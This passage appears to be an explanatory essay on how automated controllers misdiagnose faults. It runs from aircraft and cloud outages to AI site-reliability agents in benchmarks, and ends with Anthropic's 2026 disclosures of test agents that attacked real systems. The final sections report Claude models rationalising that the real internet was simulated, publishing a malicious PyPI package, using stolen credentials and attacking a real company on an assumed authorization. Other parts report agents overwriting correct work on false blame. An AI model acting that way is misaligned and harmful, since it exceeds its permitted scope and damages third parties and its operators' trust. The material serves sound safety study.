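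With two sensors, the system can only respond to a disagreement by switching the function off, as the redesigned MCAS does. A third sensor lets the function continue, but two wrong sensors can then outvote a right one. Two sensors are enough if people can manage without the function. If they can't, a third is worth having, along with a check that doesn't rely on voting.

### Limits on movement, speed and repetition

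Crystal River's cap on reactor power and the new limit on MCAS both restrict the controller's authority. Such a limit must allow the corrections the system normally needs but block any wrong correction the system couldn't survive. In some systems no limit can do both, because a real emergency needs an action that would be disastrous at any other time. A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity, as in the original MCAS, which limited the size of each command but not their total.

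A rate limit slows the controller down, as Amazon's planned restriction on removing capacity should do. This gives people or other software time to intervene, but it doesn't correct anything itself. An outage at Google in 2021, which Google's engineers describe in an article published by USENIX, shows how this can fail. A program compared each internal service's use of computing resources with its quota, and reduced quotas that seemed too high. It received a falsely low figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The program delayed the reduction for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nobody received a message about it. The program then applied the new quota and caused a major outage.

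A cap on repeats has the same effect as lowering confidence after each failure, but the system doesn't have to calculate anything. In the example where the right fix works 80% of the time, a cap of three attempts rarely stops it too early, because it fails three times in a row in only 0.8% of cases. The weak point is usually the rule for resetting the count. A defibrillator starts a new count with each episode, and the original MCAS started a new command after each use of the trim switches. A better rule resets the count only when the problem has ended, as the new MCAS does by waiting for a low angle of attack. Even then, a sensor whose readings flicker between normal and abnormal can keep resetting the count.

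### Checking whether an action had its predicted effect

Before it acts, a controller can also record what the next readings should be if its diagnosis is right. Some pacemakers do this when they shift one beat to test for a loop. On Lufthansa 1829, the aircraft's nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it while two of the angle-of-attack readings did not change. Such a check would have raised doubts about those two sensors but not the third. It would have been less useful on Lion Air 610, where the false reading still rose and fell with the aircraft.

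The check requires a reasonable prediction and enough time for the effect to appear. If it allows too little time, it will reject correct diagnoses. An automatic check with a ten-minute deadline might have undone Amazon's repair of its database address in October 2025, because new machines kept failing to launch for hours afterwards. The prediction must also not be derived from the estimate being tested, as it was in Hitomi's check of the Sun's direction.

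### Reversible steps and safe states

If a controller can undo an action quickly, a wrong diagnosis does less harm. In the example with harms of 10 and 100, if reversing the action in time reduces the 100 to 5, the confidence needed to act falls from 91% to 33%. This is a reason to try the gentlest useful step first, even if a drastic one is more likely to work.

During a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, Google's engineers tried a risky procedure for shedding load, which caused a cascading failure instead of fixing the outage. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe the incident in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, and advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the problem and testing remedies before an emergency. They also recommend applying every change to a small part of the system first and preparing a simple way to stop it, which they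 call a "Big Red Button". In one case, an engineer narrowly prevented a major outage by unplugging the desktop computer that was sending out a bad change.

Small trials take time, and they can miss harm that appears only when many devices act together, as on the Spanish grid. An action can also stop being reversible. At Perpignan, the automatic trim gradually moved the stabilizer to its full nose-up position as the aircraft slowed. The computers then switched to a simpler control mode without automatic trim, so the stabilizer stayed there. With the stabilizer in that position, full engine power pushed the nose up further than the captain could counter with the stick. He could have moved the stabilizer with a hand wheel, and the crew had a message to do so, but nobody did.

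When no reversible step is available, a controller may be able to put the system into a safe state, where it can wait for repair. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Crystal River's reactor shut down automatically, although the plant still needed cooling afterwards. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state and must stay under control until it lands.

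A fallback mode is the closest an aircraft in flight can get to a safe state, and its value depends on the crew. Switching to simpler controls solved the problem for Lufthansa 1829 but contributed to the loss of the aircraft at Perpignan. In July 2026, an air-data unit failed on a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow. According to the BEA's preliminary notice, *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, the failure triggered a stall warning, and the crew continued in a fallback mode. After another stall warning at 3,000 feet, they declared a full emergency and landed safely.

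### Handing control to people

Most of these safeguards end by handing the problem to a person. Automation can make it harder for that person to notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

A controller that works well keeps its readings close to their targets as a fault gets worse, until the controller reaches its limit. Before then, the fault shows up only in the size of the controller's corrections. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way, so that the trend becomes visible only once it is out of control.

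*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in 1985, which would have turned the aircraft to the right. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limit of its authority, and by then the crew had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled over and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it, badly damaged. Limiting an autopilot's authority is usually a safeguard, but here the limit turned a slow problem into a sudden one.

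Norman argues that the missing feedback was at fault, not the automation. A human co-pilot correcting for the same engine would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more, so Norman suggests that autopilots should report unusual effort too. In another incident, an autopilot was compensating for a large fuel leak without alerting the crew, but luckily the flight engineer noticed that one tank was emptying when it should not have been. The captain then saw that the control wheel was turned to one side, and the crew discovered that the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

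The co-pilot comparison is a thought experiment, and one of Norman's own cases shows that adding a person does not guarantee feedback. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer suspected nothing, because this captain rarely answered anyway. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Both examples still support Norman's point about feedback.

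Better feedback would not solve all the problems Bainbridge identified. People cannot keep their attention on a source of information for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators who rarely control a plant by hand lose the skill, and they need it most when the automation has failed and the plant is behaving strangely. They also need time to understand the plant's condition. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this, whereas somebody who takes over in an emergency has to act at once.

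Air France 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board, is an extreme example. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, ice blocked the airspeed probes, and the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They pulled the nose up and the plane stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the chief investigator said the co-pilots never understood that the plane had stalled (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

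Bainbridge recommends regular practice, by hand or in a simulator, and automatic alarms for unusual changes. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they get the least experience of handling problems. Bainbridge also argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. This conflicts with the common aim of letting performance decline gradually, an approach Walcer and colleagues recommend for Google's services. A system can do both if it gives users slightly worse service while sending engineers a clear alarm.

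### The case for strong automation

Each of these safeguards makes a controller slower, weaker or quicker to give up, and some faults develop too fast for a controller to hold back. The Spanish grid collapsed within half a minute. Bainbridge accepts that people cannot handle failures that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, and that these need an automatic response, however expensive. Bainbridge concludes that nobody should build the plant if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

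Automation can also be useful before anyone has fully diagnosed a failure. In March 2023, several network devices failed at almost the same time in a few of Google's data centres. The outage lasted six days and affected an estimated 70% of Google's services to some degree. Walcer and colleagues conclude that software should start a remedy by itself if there is a clear signal of a particular failure, and that engineers can sometimes look for the cause later. This fits their warning about risky remedies, as long as the automatic remedy does little harm when the signal is wrong.

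A controller that stops when in doubt may stop just when it is needed, because the doubt and the danger often have the same cause. Ice that blocks sensors also makes an aircraft harder to fly, and a short circuit that distorts an inverter's readings, as at Blue Cut, also leaves the grid in need of power. How cautious it is to stop depends on how much harm doing nothing would cause. The 737 MAX flies adequately without MCAS, so it is sensible to switch MCAS off when its sensors disagree. For a patient whose heart may have stopped pumping, a defibrillator that waits for certainty would be worse than one that sometimes gives an unnecessary shock.

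### Looking for the flaw before the accident

Designers can choose sensible safeguards only if they know which misdiagnoses are possible. Leveson's method for finding them is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas divides it into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which controllers act on what and which information comes back.
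3. List the control actions that would be unsafe, and the circumstances in which they would be.
4. Work out scenarios in which the controller could take those actions.

Google's account in USENIX applies the steps to the quota program. Reducing a quota is unsafe if the service actually needs more than the new quota allows. The engineers consider whether this could result from an error in the program itself, wrong or missing feedback, a command that never arrives, or an error in the system that carries out the command. When they consider feedback, they examine how the program's measure of each service's usage is calculated, which involves combining data from several collectors in a complicated way. If the result is too low, the program will work as designed and deprive the service of resources. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program adjusted quotas but understood its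 feedback less well.

For the A321, designers using STPA would look for ways the stall protection could lower the nose when the true angle of attack is safe. One way is for two vanes to freeze at the same angle. An analysis limited to single-sensor failures could miss this scenario, because the vote handles the failure of one sensor. STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, so designers still need other evidence to decide whether a third sensor or a new check is worth adding.

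Google reports finding hundreds of such scenarios in some of its most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus gives an example in which a four-box diagram immediately showed that one controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions. These results suggest that STPA can find plausible design flaws with a reasonable amount of work. They don't measure how many outages it prevents. Some of the scenarios might never have occurred, and Google does not compare the list with what the same engineers would have found by another method. The quota example explains an outage that had already happened, when the relevant question was easier to ask. All of this evidence comes from people who use or teach the method.

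STPA is difficult to learn, too. Google's instructors found that two days were not enough to teach engineers how much detail to put in a control structure. About half of the people who registered for a later three-day workshop attended, and most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google has since been developing a self-paced course in which engineers start analysing their own system as they learn. It is also adapting the method to be more practical for commercial software, according to Google's *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*.

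## How well AI agents diagnose and repair running systems

The quota program that caused a major outage at Google compared two numbers and acted on the difference. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Unlike the quota program, it can read a failing service's logs, check its settings, search its source code and write down a theory of what went wrong before it acts. Several companies now sell such agents for site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping online services running.

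The agent is the controller in a feedback loop. When an alert arrives, the agent runs commands to inspect the system, settles on a diagnosis, changes something and inspects the system again. A load balancer with health checks follows the same loop, but its designers chose the measurement and the remedy in advance. An agent chooses both as it works, so its possible mistakes are harder for designers to list beforehand.

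### A process model made of text

In a thermostat's process model, each new reading replaces the last. An agent's process model comes partly from training and partly from text it collects while it works, such as alerts, log lines, configuration files, manuals and its own earlier conclusions.

Most of this text is there because the agent requested it. If the agent never inspects the broken component, its diagnosis may be wrong even when every statement in its process model is true. Old conclusions also stay in the text, so the model rereads an early guess alongside the real measurements before each later step. Hitomi's filter similarly kept checking new star tracker readings against a false estimate.

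How much information an agent keeps between restarts depends on its set-up. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restarted several agents every two minutes during long tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex resumed the same conversation each time. Anthropic's Claude Code began a new one but could read notes it had written earlier. A simpler agent received only the alert history and a list of the incidents it had already opened.

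Text can also express things that a sensor value can't, such as a cause, a doubt or an alternative explanation. But unlike a Kalman filter's estimate, a sentence in an agent's notes has no numerical measure of uncertainty unless someone designs the agent to produce one.

### Ninety failures in a live system

In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke working applications and tested agents on them. The applications ran on Kubernetes, software that starts and restarts programs across many machines. The 90 problems included wrong network ports, missing settings and failing disks. In each run, the agent submitted a written diagnosis and then tried to repair the system.

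Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model that also powered two of the four set-ups tested, graded each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault was, what it was and how far it extended. A diagnosis needed at least seven favourable answers to pass. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model agreed with a human expert 95% of the time. Programs judged the repairs by checking the live system.

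The researchers ran each problem three times with each combination of agent and model, and repeated the whole set with brief, irrelevant faults that cleared up by themselves, such as a program crashing and restarting. Two of these faults began every five minutes, and each lasted two minutes.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Correct diagnosis with disturbances | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
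|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 76.2% | 34.6% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 67.9% | 21.7% |

The last two columns are for runs without disturbances. Stratus is a research agent built for this kind of work. By July 2026 the developers of all three models had released successors, so these rates may understate what current agents can do.

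On average, the agents issued between 19 and 28 read-only commands before changing anything, but Clark and colleagues found that they consistently mistook the first plausible anomaly for the failure they were looking for. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting that it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus noticed that another program had a low memory limit and raised it, which did not restore the missing setting, while Claude Code investigated the shop's monitoring software.

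Sometimes an agent kept its first explanation even after finding evidence for the right one. In another problem, somebody had changed a database password, and a program that depended on the database kept crashing because it could not log in. Agents often blamed a lack of memory, even though they had seen the basic network connection succeed and the database connection fail, which fits a login problem much better. In one run, the agent listed the password command several times as a possible cause and still settled on memory.

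### Repairs that succeed after a wrong diagnosis

Repairs succeeded 68 to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22 to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Part of this gap probably arises because simple failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair. Still, agents often repaired the system after a wrong diagnosis. In the undisturbed runs of Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, three in ten successful repairs followed a diagnosis that had failed the grader's test.

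Clark and colleagues describe two ways an agent could fix a failure it had misdiagnosed. It might recognize a symptom and apply a common remedy that worked, without knowing why. Or it might see that the failure persisted, drop its first diagnosis and try another, which amounts to lowering its confidence after a failed fix. In the undisturbed runs, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also issued 66 read-only commands during the repair stage after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 17 after a correct one, so it was looking for new evidence as well as trying again.

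This pattern did not always hold. With disturbances, the same agent averaged 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.55 after a correct one, and its repair rate after wrong diagnoses fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. With Kimi K2.5, Stratus made about the same number of attempts whether its diagnosis was right or wrong.

Stratus has separate agents for detecting a failure, diagnosing it, repairing it and undoing a repair. If a repair fails, Stratus can return the system to its earlier state before trying another, which keeps failed repairs from accumulating. Without this, an agent that mistakenly raises a memory limit, changes a port and adds servers makes its fourth attempt on a system with three unnecessary changes. *STRATUS* (Chen, 2025) reports that Stratus repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents on two older sets of test problems.

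In ITBench, one of those sets, a program that simply kept restarting software could "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems, Clark and colleagues note, because the restarts cleared the alert without removing the defect. SREGym checks the system instead of the alerts. Stratus had the highest repair rate in SREGym's undisturbed runs, 78.5%, which Clark and colleagues attribute to undoing and retrying. But Claude Code repaired 75.6% with the same model, and in the runs with disturbances it repaired 76.3% while Stratus repaired 61.1%. These results therefore show at best a small advantage from undoing and retrying, although repair rates do not measure how much damage the failed attempts did.

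Undoing a repair also requires a reliable sign that it has failed, but a correct repair can take time to show its effect, as Amazon's did in October 2025. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists rollback among the recommended practices for AI agents but finds that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

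### Overload and failing disks

SREGym also contains metastable failures, which continue after their trigger has ended. In one, a service waits only 50 milliseconds for each answer and retries up to 30 times. With 3,000 requests arriving each second, a brief shortage of processing power is enough to start a retry storm. A complete repair requires correcting the bad setting, lifting the capacity limit that made the system vulnerable, and restarting the affected programs to clear the backlog.

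Agents reliably found the bad setting, which is visible in the configuration and in the records of individual requests. They almost never found the capacity restriction, which causes no error messages. In one run Codex found it but dismissed the bad setting as a side effect. No agent worked out how the two combined to cause the failure. Some repairs succeeded anyway, because the agent corrected the setting and restarted the services, and the restart cleared the excess traffic.

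In another metastable problem, an agent drew the wrong conclusion from accurate readings. A setting made every program pause far too often to reclaim unused memory. The agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between the front end and a second service, although measurements showed the second service finishing its own work in microseconds. It concluded that a network rule was delaying messages by 150 milliseconds in each direction, but no such rule existed. The agent proposed repairs aimed at that rule and never restarted the programs.

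Failing hardware was even harder to diagnose. In one problem, a disk sometimes returned errors when read, and databases crashed with an input/output error message. In nine undisturbed runs by Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22, and the passing score was 0.78. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic and application code that handled the error badly. None suggested testing the disk, a standard step for a human engineer.

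The 13 problems with failure types new to SREGym were much harder than those taken from older tests. Without disturbances, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 28% of the new problems, compared with 61% of the older ones. Its rate on the new problems rose to 49% with disturbances. There is no obvious reason why disturbances would help, so the results for this small group are probably unstable.

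### Harm compared with doing nothing

A repair rate counts a harmless failed repair the same as a disastrous one. To measure the harm, Tian and colleagues compared each run with a no-action baseline, a run with the same faults in which nobody intervened. They divided the number of user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds by the number in the baseline. A result of 100% means users were as badly off as if the agent had done nothing.

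The tests used three applications with 11 to 41 services each. About 60 faults arrived over an hour at an increasing rate, with an average of roughly six active at a time. Each fault lasted four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it. The agents had to work from a stream of alerts, and 39% to 76% of the alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one active fault.

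Tian and colleagues compared ten methods, nine of which used a language model. They ran those nine with two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows how often some of these methods located the fault and its cause, and how much harm users suffered.

| Method | Located, Kimi K2.5 | Harm, Kimi K2.5 | Located, GPT-5.6 Luna | Harm, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 39.8% | 150.5% | 10.5% | 93.5% |
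| COCA | 1.7% | 132.3% | 25.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 3.9% | 131.7% | 13.8% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 0.6% | 124.3% | 3.4% | 77.4% |
| Keep-agent | 49.1% | 92.1% | 31.3% | 84.5% |
| ORBIT | 0% | 92.8% | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The first four methods left users worse off than no action when run with Kimi K2.5, but better off when run with GPT-5.6 Luna. The tenth method, a fixed runbook without a language model, reached 111%. It matched each type of alert to one action, such as restarting a program or returning it to its previous version. If the same program raised an alert again after the runbook had closed the incident, the runbook opened a new incident and looked up the action again, with no rule to stop it from repeating a remedy that didn't work. Only four of its 179 actions reached a fault that was later repaired.

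The study does not attribute the extra harm to misdiagnosis, and its figures do not fit that explanation well. For COCA, Codex and OpsMem, the model that located more causes also did less harm, but for RAG, the model that located more causes did more harm. RAG makes a single model call every two minutes, and its code carries out the resulting plan as written. With Kimi K2.5, RAG located more causes than almost any other method and did the most harm.

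Misdirected actions alone can't explain the difference in results between RAG and Keep-agent. Both use the same prompt and the same kind of plan, but fixed rules group most of Keep-agent's alerts. With Kimi K2.5, RAG carried out 68 actions and Keep-agent 69, and nearly half of each method's actions hit services that had no active fault of their own. Yet RAG ended at 150% of the baseline and Keep-agent at 92%.

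Chance may explain some of it. ORBIT changed nothing with either model, but its runs still came out up to seven points below the baseline. OpsMem carried out only five actions in three runs with Kimi K2.5 and finished at 124%, so either a few changes did a lot of damage or the system varied a lot on its own. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the two methods with the lowest harm figures, OpsMem (77%) and Claude Code (81%), had no confirmed repairs. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one no-action recording as the reference. The results are good evidence that agents can make a service worse, but weak evidence of how much worse.

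The conditions were also severe. Each agent had 110 seconds per turn, and each run had to cost less than $8. Neither model was the most capable available, and the researchers chose the fault rate to stress the agents rather than to imitate a typical hour. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. In shorter tests with five faults that stayed until the end, a simple agent called ReAct repaired half of them with Kimi K2.5. It repaired 18% when there were ten such faults, and 0.6% in the long runs. The shorter tests differed in other ways too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the load.

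Many failed repairs had the right target but the wrong remedy. In the long runs with Kimi K2.5, 44 of ReAct's 46 actions targeted services with active faults, but none of those faults was repaired. In another run, Claude Code correctly identified a service that was using a faulty software version. It made two configuration changes that had no effect, and a safety filter rejected a third attempt. It then returned the service to the previous version, but the test software removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair could take effect. Keep-agent applied the right remedy to the same type of fault in another application within about three minutes.

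### Right answers without confirmation

Even a correct diagnosis may be partly a guess. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded failures. The test software replays stored responses to diagnostic commands, so every model can investigate the same incident. On average, the models identified the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of cases in one application and 49% in the other.

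Wang and colleagues also specified the evidence an investigator would need to confirm each diagnosis, allowing for different routes to the same conclusion. GPT-5 gave the right answer without complete evidence in 33% of cases in the first application and 29% in the second. Some agents named the right cause without tracing the failure to the component where it began. These gaps don't lower an agent's score in a test of diagnosis alone. But an agent that also makes repairs has less reason to trust such an answer, because it can't tell that an unconfirmed diagnosis is wrong until the repair fails.

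*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning of six openly available models across 48,000 simulated diagnoses. A seventh model checked about 3,000 of the records for 16 kinds of error. Four errors were most clearly linked to wrong answers: settling on one hypothesis too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief after evidence contradicted it. When one of these was present, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower.

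Two of the four errors match the behaviour that Clark and colleagues saw in SREGym. The link between the errors and wrong answers does not prove that one caused the other, since a difficult case could produce both. Several of the models were also small or old, and each case had only one fault. Surprisingly, removing the records of calls between services often improved accuracy. Those records were long and full of irrelevant detail, and the models tended to focus on them and neglect other evidence.

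Written answers can be hard to grade, too. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) asked models for causes and remedies based on 950 incident reports from cloud companies. The models tended to propose generic remedies. The researchers also warn that an answer can closely resemble the correct text but name the wrong cause.

### Testing for escalation

Stratus's extra attempts in SREGym partly count as escalation, but undoing a failed repair and trying a different one is roughly what an agent should do. As problems mounted in SRE-Marathon, the agents mostly responded by writing more reports. With Kimi K2.5, ReAct's reports rose from about 4 to 36 per turn during a run, while no method averaged more than 5.3 attempted changes per turn in any ten-minute period. The short turns may have limited the agents, and the counts don't measure whether their actions became more drastic.

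In a more direct test, *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including several newer than those in SREGym, a false diagnosis and measured the damage. In each of 365 tasks, the agent started with demonstrably correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session. It then received a message or found a document that falsely blamed this work for a failure. The agent had no access to the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In some tasks a stronger accusation followed, much as it would if a problem persisted.

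The agents damaged the correct work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 19.7% with Claude Opus 5, 48.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.1% with MiniMax M2.7. The tasks were designed to invite this mistake, so the rates don't indicate how often it happens in ordinary use. Accusations were especially effective when they appeared in the project's own documents, which agents normally treat as reliable.

Stronger models often took harmful actions after finding evidence against them. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol found that no replacement was available and that removing the certificate's entry would disable secure connections. It removed the entry anyway, which took the site offline for secure traffic. Its process model already contained the facts needed for a safe decision, so a better diagnosis would not have been enough to prevent this.

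The study comes close to measuring escalation, but the false diagnosis comes from outside the agent, and the harm score depends on the final state of the work, not on whether each step went further than the last. It also tested safeguards on two of the models. Without safeguards, these models damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before deleting or reversing verified work cut the rate to 13.2%. Software that blocked such actions until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed them cut it to 11.9%, and a version that blocked them only when the agent seemed to be accepting false blame cut it to 10.8%. Because every accusation in the tasks was false, the results do not show how often these safeguards would block a needed repair.

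## AI agents that keep acting on a false belief

In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the agent was given a false diagnosis. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents that occurred during tests of hacking ability, with agents running on versions of its Claude model. Anthropic's prompts told the agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The agents kept to the false belief for hours while contrary evidence came in, and they broke into computers that belonged to real organizations.

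The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompts did not limit where the model could look for it. The models ran without the safeguards that block such activity in Anthropic's released products.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents that the company found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models "arguably reasonably" took real systems for simulated ones. Realistic details were weak evidence that a system was real, because designers try to make such exercises look real. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three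 models stopped by itself when it realized its target was real.

Anthropic revised its explanation six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which adds a fourth incident and attributes the models' behaviour to two faults. One is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify the model's actions. The other is recklessness, or being willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said they believed. The operational failure is still part of the explanation, because the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

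Most of the evidence for the revision comes from Anthropic's research on its own models, although the company published the record of the most serious run so that others could analyse it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from that investigation. It was based solely on the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

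### Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognize the certificate authorities that verified its secure connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

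The authorities and the date were real. Mythos 5 had presumably learned from text that ended before 2026, so part of its process model was out of date and made a correct reading look false. Later, when security companies' scanners installed the package, it also mistook them for scripted actors in the exercise.

In this run, the model escalated its actions as well as misdiagnosing the failure. It needed an account to publish the package, so it tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and tried to get money to pay for one. Each failure led it further outside the exercise. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had installed it by then, and the model had used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. It was preparing another package when the session timed out.

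To test whether Mythos 5 could recognize the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output from the run, without the surrounding context, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. In its written reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as real and 72% as part of the simulation, and it had ignored the question for the rest. The comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies had to answer a question that the original could ignore, and they had not read that there was no internet access.

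In a second set of experiments, researchers edited the record of the run and let the model continue from there for five turns. When it resumed at the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of continuations without signs of a real system and 88% with them. It acted outside the exercise in roughly 45% of continuations in both cases.

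Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When the researchers added a line saying the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated place to upload it.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also worked, but its effect faded. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns had followed it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it contributed to the model's biased reading of evidence.

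### Acting on a small doubt

When researchers paused the run to ask, Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that its actions might do real harm. When they then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and said its environment was certainly simulated. In 7%, it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this estimate a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2% at most.

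Even a 2% chance that the system was real might have been a good reason to stop. Suppose, for illustration, that attacking a real system does 100 times as much harm as solving the exercise is worth. The expected harm is then about five times the expected benefit at a 5% chance, and about twice the benefit at 2%. The model could have looked for better evidence before going on, but Anthropic found that it never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

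Recklessness is therefore a separate fault from the false belief. In Leveson's scheme, it lies in the rule for choosing an action based on the process model. A more accurate estimate would not have helped much if the agent would have acted on almost any estimate short of certainty.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model, which Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5, reached the real internet while looking for its target machine, which had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model at least investigated where it was, but after long deliberation and a series of tests it wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It then broke into a neighbouring system that it took for another competitor's target. Eventually it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped the attack.

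Anthropic had found this behaviour encouraging in July, but replays suggested it was luck. When researchers restarted the model from the moment it recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of cases. It never backed off when they replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

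The model might eventually have stopped despite the low rate. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Giving the model a way out of the task had a much larger effect. When researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible exercise without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to use such an exit after accidentally making its own target unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and in between it attacked an outside system that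 it mistook for part of the exercise.

### The model that assumed permission

The fictional company in Claude Opus 4.7's exercise had almost the same name as a real one. When the model found the real company's website, it correctly wrote that the site and its users were real, but it attacked anyway, downloading user data and deleting an account.

The false belief was about permission. When researchers interrupted the run with questions, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system. It tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organizers.

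More evidence that the site was real made little difference. In replays, the model interacted with the real site in about 69% of cases, and in about 67% after researchers added a record showing an established business. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%, and most of those interactions were limited to reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

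Opus 4.7 behaved much like a conventional controller with one wrong value in its process model, because correcting its false belief changed its action. But it had made almost no effort to check that belief. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

### Did the task shape the belief?

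In a conventional controller, a false reading drives the action, but the goal doesn't affect the reading. On Lufthansa 1829, for example, ice froze the vanes regardless of what the flight computers were programmed to do. With Mythos 5, the goal may also have influenced the false belief. The model concluded on weak grounds that the internet was simulated, which allowed it to continue the task.

If the drive to finish a task can shape an agent's belief, correcting that belief may only lead the agent to another that serves the same purpose. Anthropic saw something like this when it replayed the internal model's deliberation with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. In these replays, the model never engaged the real targets, but it always began searching for simulated ones that might be valid. Anthropic thinks this could make the model prone to mistaking another real system for a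 simulated one.

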